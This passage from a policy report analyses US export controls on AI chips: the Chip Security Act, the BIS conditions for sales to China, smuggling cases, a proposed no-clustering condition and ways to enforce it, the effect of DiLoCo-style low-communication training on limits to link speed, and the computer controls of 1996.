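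That comparison is complicated because Nvidia often doesn't deliver to the final user. El Dia's *Nvidia bajo presión* notes that a chip may pass through several companies that build it into boards and servers before it reaches a data center. A rule that makes "the exporter" responsible must therefore specify whether it means the chip designer, which can build the monitoring tools, or the server manufacturer, which knows where it sent the server.

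### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring something similar by law. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exporters to protect advanced AI chips against diversion with a "chip security mechanism". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

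As of 5 December 2026 the act was not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the act needed to enter the final defense bill. Negotiators had made minimal changes but had not released the text. The same package will include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* reported that the White House has signaled support for some of the chip measures.

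The bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version for the House defense bill in June. The final text may differ, but this version shows how the scheme would work. It accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization that the Commerce Department considers reliable, if it keeps secure control of the chips throughout;
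- timed signals between the chips and trusted landmarks.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. Microsoft might only have to sign statements about its own data center in Warsaw, while an unfamiliar cloud company in Southeast Asia might have to answer timed signals. The hospital could vouch for itself only if the department judged it reliable.

Under the June deadlines, the Commerce Department would have 210 days after enactment to report on suitable methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finalize them. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, exporters may have no new duties until December 2027. The original bill allowed only 180 days, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise.

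Rehman also criticizes the bill for specifying "periodic" audits instead of unannounced ones, since an operator that knows the date can prepare. The criticism is fair, although the department could still require unannounced audits. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors use both kinds, and that American officials learned in the 1990s how much inspection visits depend on the host government's consent.

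The bill's reporting requirement grew weaker between March and June. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, required the final regulations to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in an allowed place. Under the June version, the regulations "may include" this duty. If they omit it, an exporter could notice that 300 chips had stopped responding and have no specific duty under the act to report them. The June text also allows but does not require the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would let officials add up small purchases from different suppliers.

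The act is broader than the monitoring condition in the 2026 draft because it would apply to sales of any size. The draft offered exporters an exemption from licensing in return for monitoring. The act would not reward compliance, except that the Commerce Department must consider recommending easier access for countries whose chips have these mechanisms.

### Duties already in the rules

Until such a law takes effect, exporters' duties come mostly from BIS's guidance and from conditions on particular sales. Exporters can check for most of the warning signs listed in the May 2025 guidance before a sale, but they will notice a sudden jump in orders only if they keep monitoring their customers.

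The guidance doesn't require exporters to track chips after delivery. But under American export rules, a company that sees a warning sign must look into it, and it can't protect itself by deciding not to ask. If a supplier hears that servers it sold to a firm in Kuala Lumpur have turned up elsewhere, it can't keep filling that firm's orders without looking into the report.

#### The January 2026 conditions for China

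BIS set more detailed duties in January 2026, when it made some chip sales to China possible. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, the exporter must certify that it has met the following conditions, among others.

| Condition | What BIS requires |
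|---|---|
| Customer checks | The exporter describes how the buyer will screen its customers and keep out military and other prohibited users |
| Remote users | The exporter lists the intended cloud customers that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named countries, or have a parent company there |
| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States confirms the chips' specifications before export |
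| Quantity | Exports of a product to China and Macau stay within 50 percent of the computing power of that product shipped to US customers |
| Physical security | The exporter describes how the buyer protects the site |

The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. The tests guard against a seller shipping chips more powerful than its license allows. They don't help with monitoring after the sale, because a chip that passes can still reach an unauthorized user.

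BIS measures the 50 percent limit in aggregate TPP, from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Since all H200s with the same specifications have the same TPP, the limit is half the number of chips shipped to American customers. If they had received 600,000 H200s, 300,000 could go to China and Macau. Those 300,000 would have nearly as much computing power as the largest allowance for a national operator under the 2025 diffusion rule. The limit protects American customers' share of supply but does not restrict how many chips one Chinese buyer may have in one place.

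The list of remote users comes closest to monitoring what happens after delivery. A Chinese cloud company must tell the exporter which customers it expects to serve, and unless BIS agrees, it may not give the weights of models trained on the chips to users missing from the application. But the list covers only the customers expected at the time of the application, and a cloud company's customers change every week. BIS promises to check exporters' certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it doesn't name those methods. The November 2026 rule goes further for data centers outside China, requiring continuing customer checks and monthly reports.

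These conditions have barely been tested in practice. Alper and Nellis reported in March that security requirements had held up the shipments, and according to Eastland, Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

### Smuggling and enforcement

The case for monitoring depends on how many chips are smuggled, and nobody knows the number. The CNAS paper estimates tens to hundreds of thousands for 2024, a range wide enough to support almost any policy. The *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips between April and July 2025, which would mean about 20,000 chips at $50,000 per H100, the price implied by one smuggler's order.

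Investigators have traced individual chips worth much less than that. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, but this doesn't show that any of the hardware reached China. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed for suspected diversion, which it denies. Mint reports that the Commerce Department recently added the company to a trade blacklist.

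Criminal cases give firmer evidence, although most of the public claims are allegations. In March 2026, American prosecutors accused the Super Micro co-founder of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The following week, the Justice Department announced charges against two Americans and a Chinese national over a plan to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. Those figures come from a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Pass the Chip Security Act*, and imply a price of $283,000 per chip, far above the market rate. The 600 items may have been servers. If each held eight chips, the case would involve 4,800 chips at a plausible price of about $35,000 each.

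The same article describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse to hide a diversion. If that is true, dummy servers could fool an inspector who only counts boxes, but not one who requires each chip to sign a random number.

A count also goes out of date when chips are moved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed. He later acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China. Separately, Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, and the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Blackwell chips support Nvidia's signed checks, so regular location checks might have revealed the move within days, provided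 that the Malaysian customer had to run the software and someone followed up when it stopped running.

#### Who would follow up

The Chip Security Act would add little to BIS's capacity for inspections abroad. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to create work for the equivalent of 10 full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). That is less than a third of Anthropic's estimate of the cost of 1,700 H100s.

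That estimate covers writing regulations, processing license applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. It does not cover visits to data centers, so exporters and auditors would have to do most of the checking. Ten BIS employees could be enough if the system produced a short list of suspicious sites, but they could not investigate thousands of unexplained gaps in reporting.

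### Objections to monitoring

#### Technical feasibility and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says the company's experts told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later largely settled the question of feasibility for cooperative customers. It is still uncertain whether location checks can withstand a determined smuggler with a laboratory.

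In August 2025 Nvidia argued that remote controls would make chips less secure. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch disables a chip remotely. The June version of the Chip Security Act addresses this concern by not directing the Commerce Department to require kill switches, limits on where a chip will run, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully weaken cybersecurity.

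The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the act, argues that location checks need only a software update and so create no new hardware vulnerabilities. But software can have vulnerabilities too, and a central database of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies. The worry about kill switches also has some basis, because IAPS suggested that regulators might one day lock misused chips remotely, once the chips have suitable controls. A customer in Warsaw may reasonably ask whether a system that only locates chips today will later be used to disable them.

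#### Privacy and sovereignty

A location check needs only a signed number and the time it took to arrive. Nvidia's wider service collects much more, including how busy the chips are. These readings cover the machines rather than the customer's data, but a supplier could still use them to tell when a cloud company was short of capacity or losing business. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring only the location check and leaving the other readings optional.

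Governments have their own reasons to object. If the United States recorded the location and user of every advanced chip in Poland, for example, it would have a map of that country's AI infrastructure. The June version of the act directs the Commerce Department to be flexible where a country's privacy laws, or its laws on keeping data within its borders, make the usual methods difficult. Some governments also want the information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies there buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorized exports. Sharing the records with the host government would make the arrangement less one-sided, but it would help prevent diversion only where that government wants to stop it.

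#### Cost and competition

Some critics think monitoring will drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

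However, the satellite rules were much more burdensome than a location check, and Huawei's sales inside China show little about what a hospital in Poland would choose. The comparison is more worrying where buyers could get comparable chips without monitoring. The June version of the act lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other legal powers can't solve the problem.

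#### Sellers as police

Exporters have a financial reason not to monitor their customers closely. Nvidia, for example, could lose billions of dollars in orders by reporting a large buyer. It can also use monitoring to gain power over smaller customers, since a cloud company that depends on its chips can hardly refuse its monitoring software. The penalties for export violations give exporters a reason to monitor more closely, but only if BIS can find out what they knew.

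Nvidia is still the natural choice to build the tools, because it controls the keys and the software in its chips, but it doesn't have to judge the results too. Independent operators could run the landmarks, and BIS could be notified of failed checks at the same time as the exporter. The June version of the act lets the Commerce Department verify a chip's location itself and demand information from anyone in the supply chain, so the department could set up such an arrangement if it had the staff. The 2026 draft, as Reuters described it, made the exporter responsible for monitoring and included no outside check on the exporter's work.

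## What a no-clustering condition forbids and how it could be enforced

To qualify for the small-installation exemption in the 2026 draft, a buyer would have had to accept software that kept its chips from being "linked to other chips to form a 'cluster'". This is a paraphrase by the journalists Alper and Nellis. The Commerce Department never published the text, so its exact wording is unknown. Press accounts don't name any program that would have satisfied the condition.

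Taken literally, the condition would forbid almost any use of modern AI chips, because the chips arrive already wired together in racks. The drafters must have meant to forbid only links beyond some permitted group of chips.

### How data centers connect chips

Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes three kinds of network: "scale-up" within a tightly built system such as a rack, "scale-out" between racks at one site, and "scale-across" between sites.

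In a GB300 NVL72 rack, the scale-up network joins 72 GPUs through Nvidia's NVLink connections. Engineers often split one layer of an AI model among the chips of a rack, which then need very fast links because they must exchange partial results many times during each training step. A thousand GB300s fill about 14 racks.

Racks usually connect to each other through Ethernet or a similar technology called InfiniBand. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives figures for the previous-generation GB200 rack. It has 18 trays, each with four ports running at 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), for a total of 28,800 Gbit/s. A business internet connection might run at 10 Gbit/s.

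Companies are increasingly networking separate sites because single buildings are running short of power and space. Google has introduced a network design called Virgo that lets it treat a whole campus as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for longer distances, according to Tom's Hardware. Google had already split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

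Distance is a fairly small obstacle to clustering for an owner who can pay for fiber. A signal in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so it crosses 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimated that 23 American sites would need links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable to exchange results at every training step. The links would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. Under a no-clustering condition, regulators therefore can't assume that chips in different cities are separate.

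### A definition of no-clustering

A workable condition could forbid any chip in an approved set from exchanging data with an AI chip outside the set as part of one computation.

The approved set is a list of specific chips that the buyer may freely connect to one another. An exchange means data going both ways, including through an ordinary computer or a storage service. A hospital could therefore download someone else's finished model and adapt it on its own chips. One computation means all the work of training one model or of producing one answer from a finished model.

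It is unclear whether the draft would have treated each rack or the whole installation as the approved set. A buyer of 999 chips would have been limited to 14 small, separate clusters under the first reading, but could have run a single cluster of 999 under the second. The second reading fits the reported threshold better, because a cluster of 999 would still be too small to count as a medium-sized installation.

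A simpler condition would limit the speed of connections to outside chips, regardless of what the data was for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces one such proposal to a BIS request for comment. It would have limited communication with chips outside a preauthorized group to less than 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gbit/s), a fiftieth of the speed of one port on a GB200 rack. BIS had also used link speed in 2022 to decide which chips to control. An inspector can measure speed without knowing what a buyer is computing, but in some cases a speed limit would allow what a ban on shared computation would forbid, or the reverse.

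| Case | Ban on shared computation | Limit of 8 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sister companies join two 900-chip sites by fast fiber and train one model | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same sites exchange model updates once an hour over a slower link | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Separate copies of a model answer queries from one queue | Allowed | Allowed, if the traffic stays below the limit |
| A buyer resells one rack | Allowed, if the approved sets change | Allowed, if the approved sets change |

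#### Two sites joined by fiber

Each sister company has fewer than 1,000 chips and might claim the exemption, unless the government counts the two companies, which have 1,800 chips together, as one owner. At peak 16-bit speed, one site would need about 17 months to perform 10^26 operations, and both sites together would need about eight and a half months.

Using separate installations to train one model would clearly break the condition. Owning a fiber link between them would not necessarily break it, because the same cable could carry payroll records and backups. Inspectors could easily check compliance with a ban on such links, but the ban would also stop sister companies from sharing an ordinary corporate network.

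#### One exchange an hour

Suppose instead that each site trains its own copy of the model and sends 200 gigabytes of changes to the other every hour. That averages less than half a gigabit per second, so it could stay under the speed limit. It would still break a ban on shared computation, since the sites are producing one model between them. An inspector watching the network would see a large file transfer every hour, which could look like a routine backup because many companies back up their data on a similar schedule.

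#### One queue of queries

A company could run a finished model in Warsaw and an identical copy in Kraków, with a program sending each customer's question to whichever site is less busy. Each site produces its answers without results from the other, so the two are not sharing a computation. Forbidding this arrangement would prevent a company from running a single online service from two exempt sites.

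The answer changes if the company uses the output to train the model. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model produce many attempts at a task, software scores the attempts, and a training cluster adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. The training cluster then sends the new weights back to the copies, so the copies and the cluster are part of one computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a run called INTELLECT-2 in which more than 800 computers supplied attempts over the internet. Producing the attempts used about four times as much computing power as the training itself.

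#### One rack resold

A buyer with 14 racks might sell one 72-chip rack to a company that already has 950 chips. The company would then have 1,022 chips, too many to connect together under the exemption. The company could run the rack separately, but someone would have to remove its 72 chips from the seller's approved set and stop the company from connecting them all to its existing chips.

If owners could edit the permitted groups of chips themselves, the condition would rely almost entirely on their word. If only the manufacturer could edit them, it would have to take part in every resale and repair. Repairs are a practical problem because chips in large clusters fail regularly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves open how to update a permitted group securely when the owner replaces a broken chip.

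### Possible means of enforcement

Researchers have proposed several technical ways to enforce limits on linking. They check different things and require the government to trust different people.

| Means | What it would check | Whom the government must trust | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or firmware limits | Whether a chip may connect to a particular partner | The chip designer, and the owner who installs the software | Proposed, using some existing security features |
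| Network-management software | Which devices are on the network | The data center operator | The software exists, but its use for enforcement is a proposal |
| Signed reports | Which devices each component connects to | The designer who issues the keys | Signing exists, but reports on a whole cluster are a proposal |
| Expiring licenses | Whether permission to use the chip is current | Whoever issues the licenses | In commercial use on other hardware; proposed for AI chips |
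| Fixed partners | Whether another chip belongs to the permitted group | The chip designer | Proposed |

#### Software on the buyer's machines

A chip's driver or firmware could block connections to chips outside the approved set. A driver is a program that lets an operating system control a chip, while firmware is more basic software stored on the chip or another device. Firmware is harder for a buyer to replace, because chips such as the H100 check for the manufacturer's digital signature before they run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes programming chips to connect only to a predefined list and requiring explicit authorization to enlarge their network. It adds that such firmware measures are not meant to achieve perfect security.

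If the buyer cooperates, network-management software would be the easiest place to start. O'Gara and colleagues point to existing Nvidia programs that give operators detailed information about a cluster's setup. But they doubt that a government could require such software and enforce restrictions through it without leaving easy workarounds. Network layouts also vary between data centers, which buy equipment from several suppliers, so one program might not cover everything.

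#### Signed reports of connected devices

Each chip or network switch could instead sign a list of the devices connected to it and send the list to the exporter or BIS. Such a list would be harder to fake than a statement from the buyer. Nvidia's monitoring service already uses signed reports to check a chip's software and settings, but a report on a cluster must also cover the connections between devices.

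No single component can detect the whole cluster. A server's main processor detects its own network connections, and a switch detects only the devices plugged into it. Someone would have to combine many partial reports and check for gaps. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a security processor that would request permission from an outside authority before sending data to a list of other chips. The authority could limit speed and time, or just log the request. Either way, it would learn how each cluster was organized, which some companies treat as a trade secret.

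#### Expiring licenses

Under offline licensing, a chip would work normally only while it held a current digital license. A RAND proposal summarized by Ansari would cut the chip's performance to 1 percent when the license expired. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple firmware-based design. Some companies already use this kind of hardware license commercially, according to a January 2024 CNAS report. Intel, for example, has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

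An expiring license gives the issuer something to withhold when a buyer stops sending reports or refuses an inspection, although it can't detect a forbidden link. This would make the no-clustering condition much stronger than a signed promise, but it would also give a foreign authority the power to disable a hospital's computers. Nvidia's objection to kill switches applies directly to a license that disables chips when it runs out.

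#### Chips limited to fixed partners

The most direct way to enforce the condition would be to build the limit into the chips. Under RAND's "fixed set" proposal, chips in a preauthorized group could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which each chip would check the identities of the chips it connects to and limit how many there are. A regulator could raise the cap after approving a larger cluster.

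Encryption could support either design. Chips would encrypt everything they sent, and only approved partners would receive the keys to read it. The H100 can already encrypt traffic between itself and a server's main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues expected that NVLink would need similar hardware. Chip designers have a commercial reason to add it, because encrypted links also protect valuable models from theft.

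#### What was ready in 2026

Ansari rated 20 technical and administrative mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Networking limits built into chips received the lowest rating, "speculative". Limits on cluster size imposed through outside infrastructure were rated "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit on link speed would prevent the largest training runs without affecting other high-performance computing.

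New hardware would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters, a related proposal, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. The 2026 draft covered chips already on sale and reportedly asked for software, so its drafters were probably thinking of drivers, firmware or management programs.

An earlier proposal would have addressed this gap by having officials test the safeguards before relying on them. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggested reducing the 2025 small-quantity exception in less trusted countries to about 200 H100s, the level at which exporters had to notify BIS. Buyers could still have received up to 1,700 if the chips had a new "High Security" certification from the government, with fixed sets and limits on link speed as possible features. The press accounts of the 2026 draft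 mention no certification.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that honest companies in countries under export controls would want a way to prove that they are meeting their license conditions. For a small data center that BIS had never heard of, such proof could be more useful than another signed statement.

#### The owner controls the machine

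All these methods share a basic weakness, which is that the buyer owns the equipment. The buyer's staff install the software, connect the cables and decide who enters the building. A safeguard that depends entirely on their cooperation restrains only buyers who intend to keep their promise. An exporter can observe some of what happens from a distance but can't control it.

Owning a chip does not give the buyer unlimited control over it. CNAS (2024) pointed out that iPhones use hardware protections to block unauthorized apps, even though their owners have constant physical access to them. The comparison shows that useful protection is possible, but an organization seeking a large AI cluster has far more money and expertise than most phone owners. A no-clustering limit may also be unusually fragile. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a failure on a few devices could undermine the limit for a whole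 group, whereas a license check must fail on each chip separately.

Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than hardware that is impossible to defeat. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, works on a similar principle. This approach needs inspectors to check for those signs. One inspector could trace the network cables of 14 racks in a day or so, but the press accounts mention no inspections of installations with fewer than 1,000 chips. An inspector also couldn't tell from an ordinary internet cable what data had passed through it.

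### Training with infrequent communication

A speed limit on outside connections works only if training across sites needs fast links. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method that greatly reduces this need.

#### How DiLoCo works

Data parallelism, the most common way of splitting a training run, gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and different data to work on. At every step, each group calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their results and update all the copies, which stay identical. If one connection is slow, every group has to wait.

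DiLoCo lets the copies drift apart for a while.

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, using its own share of the data.
3. The site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is its update.
4. The sites average their updates and use the result to adjust the starting weights. This adjustment also takes account of the direction of earlier changes, which works better than simply averaging the models.
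5. Every site receives the new shared weights and begins again.

If the sites communicate every 500 steps instead of every step, they send one five-hundredth as much data. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, reduces the waiting further by dividing the model into pieces and sending them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, describes a version in which each site works at its own pace. A central program combines updates from the sites that are ready, so one slow or broken site no longer stops the rest.

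Google has a reason to develop these methods regardless of export controls, because they reduce the training time lost when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, conventional training did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo. Large developers will probably keep improving the technique because their clusters are so big.

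#### A worked example

Suppose two sites are training a model with 100 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, each update is 200 gigabytes. The sites have a 10 Gbit/s connection that can carry data in both directions at once. Sending 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, takes

1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds

If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites stop computing while they exchange updates, the computing time they lose depends on how often they exchange them.

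| Steps between exchanges | Computing time | Sending time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 1,600% |
| 30 | 5 minutes | 160 seconds | 53% |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 160 seconds | 16% |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 160 seconds | 3% |

Exchanging updates at every step would make training 17 times slower, but exchanging them every 500 steps would cause hardly any delay. Streaming could hide much of the delay by sending data while the chips compute.

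Compression makes a slower connection practical. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training sites sent only the largest changes in each update, rounded to 2 bits. Each site recorded what it had left out and added it to later updates. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller than full 32-bit ones. The same compression would reduce the 200 gigabytes in the example to just under 3, which would take about two seconds to send.

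#### The cost in quality

Communicating less often can make the model worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that DiLoCo can match or even beat conventional training when the chips are split into a few groups, but that with the same total computation, its results get worse as the number of groups or the number of steps between exchanges increases.

Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight causes a loss equivalent to a 1.5-fold reduction in computing power. If that trend continued, ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same quality, and 10,000 groups would need about six times as much. The increase for ten sites is substantial, but it would not deter an organization that had no other way to get a large cluster.

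The Google team matched conventional training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, using eight groups, but *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) found that a small model performed clearly worse when trained across three different supercomputers. Communication added only 6 percent when the machines exchanged updates every 1,000 steps, but the finished model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 34.7, against 28.2 for one trained in a single place.

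Results from small models may overstate the loss for large ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work showing that DiLoCo becomes more effective as models grow. Published experiments are still far smaller than leading developers' training runs, so nobody outside those companies can estimate the loss at that scale with much confidence.

#### The largest runs

The best-documented large training runs over the ordinary internet come from start-ups and open projects that combine many contributors' computers. The table's operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates based on a common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text used in training).

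| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B, reported March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 |

The Pluralis figures come from *Agora* (2026). Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and they exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, over connections no faster than 0.5 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.11 Gbit/s for uploads.

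Covenant-72B performed about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. Training it took about one two-hundredth of the 10^26 operations that the 2025 rule set as its threshold for model weights. With the minimum of eight chips each, 20 participants had 160 chips, far fewer than one exempt installation could have had. The run shows that a fairly large model can be trained over slow connections, but not that a leading developer could train its next model that way.

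Companies with better networks have tested the methods too. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Each region could have done this within the 8 Gbit/s limit in the BIS request for comment. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. *DiLoCoX* (2025), another framework for slow networks, targets models of more than 100 billion parameters.

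Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training at the largest scale over the internet was probably technically feasible. It thought open projects would struggle to collect enough chips, since their biggest runs used about a thousandth of the computing power behind the leading models. Those runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. This is less reassuring for export controls, because a government or company that secretly bought chips through ten front companies would not have to rely on volunteers to supply them.

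### What this does to a ban on linking

A limit on connection speed would still prevent two exempt sites from working as one conventional cluster, but it would have to be extremely strict to stop them from using DiLoCo. In the worked example, if the sites exchange data every 500 steps, a limit of about 0.3 Gbit/s would only double the training time. With Covenant-72B's compression and an exchange every 30 steps, doubling the training time would require a limit of about 0.07 Gbit/s, which is slower than many home internet connections. A hospital that sends medical scans to other clinics could hardly work under such a limit.

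In the earlier example, ten front companies have 999 GB300s each. At peak speed, one company alone would need 15 months to reach 10^26 operations, while all ten joined as one cluster would need 46 days. If they trained across separate sites with DiLoCo and needed 1.6 times as much work to reach the same quality, they would take about 73 days. The ban on fast links would then delay them by less than a month, plus any time lost to communication delays and the engineering difficulties of running ten sites.

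Treating each rack as a separate approved set would hinder training more, because an organization would have to coordinate about 140 groups instead of ten. Training across that many groups would take about 2.6 times as much computation as training on a single cluster, based on Epoch AI's trend. The rule would also prevent an honest university from joining its own 14 racks, even though they contain too few chips to worry the government.

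A ban on shared computation would cover infrequent exchanges at any connection speed. But enforcing it requires finding out whether a file contains model updates, backups or patient records. If the file is encrypted, as medical records should be, the exporter can't tell from network traffic. The exporter would need reports from inside the buyer's systems, which is the most intrusive kind of monitoring.

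The ban would also affect researchers with good reasons to combine their machines. Universities often receive limited time on several supercomputers and may want to use it for one project, as in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*. If those supercomputers contained exempt chips, their owners would need permission to combine them even to train a small model. An exception for runs below a stated number of operations would avoid this, since splitting a training run of 10^22 operations between two buildings does not make the model more dangerous.

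O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralized training to weaken cluster limits more than it weakens licenses or location checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable" for the same reason and recommends them only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation over time. A fixed set of 999 chips could include a meter that records its total computation, and a regulator could ask questions when several supposedly unrelated sites ran at full power for months. The meter would count all computation regardless of how the chips were connected, but the regulator would still need to find out whether the sites were working for the same customer.

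## Earlier attempts to control linked computers

The United States has tried twice before to control computing hardware that buyers could link together. From 1996 it limited the processing power of individual computers sold to countries such as China and Russia, just as engineers around the world were learning to build powerful clusters from ordinary machines. In 2022 it limited how fast AI chips sold to China could exchange data, and a Chinese company then trained a highly capable model on chips with slower links. Both episodes help in judging whether the 2026 draft's size bands and no-clustering condition would have worked.

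### The computer controls of 1996

In the 1990s, officials worried that high-performance computers would help other countries design nuclear weapons, missiles and submarines. They rated these machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

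| Tier | Examples | Requirement in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No license |
| 2 | South America, Southeast Asia, South Africa | License above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | License above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Almost complete ban |

For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to decide whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian. Exporters soon misjudged some buyers. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory at Sarov where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, and a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute. The Sun computer went back to the United States. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the IBM machines to a commercial computing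 center in the same town.

### Advance notice and inspections

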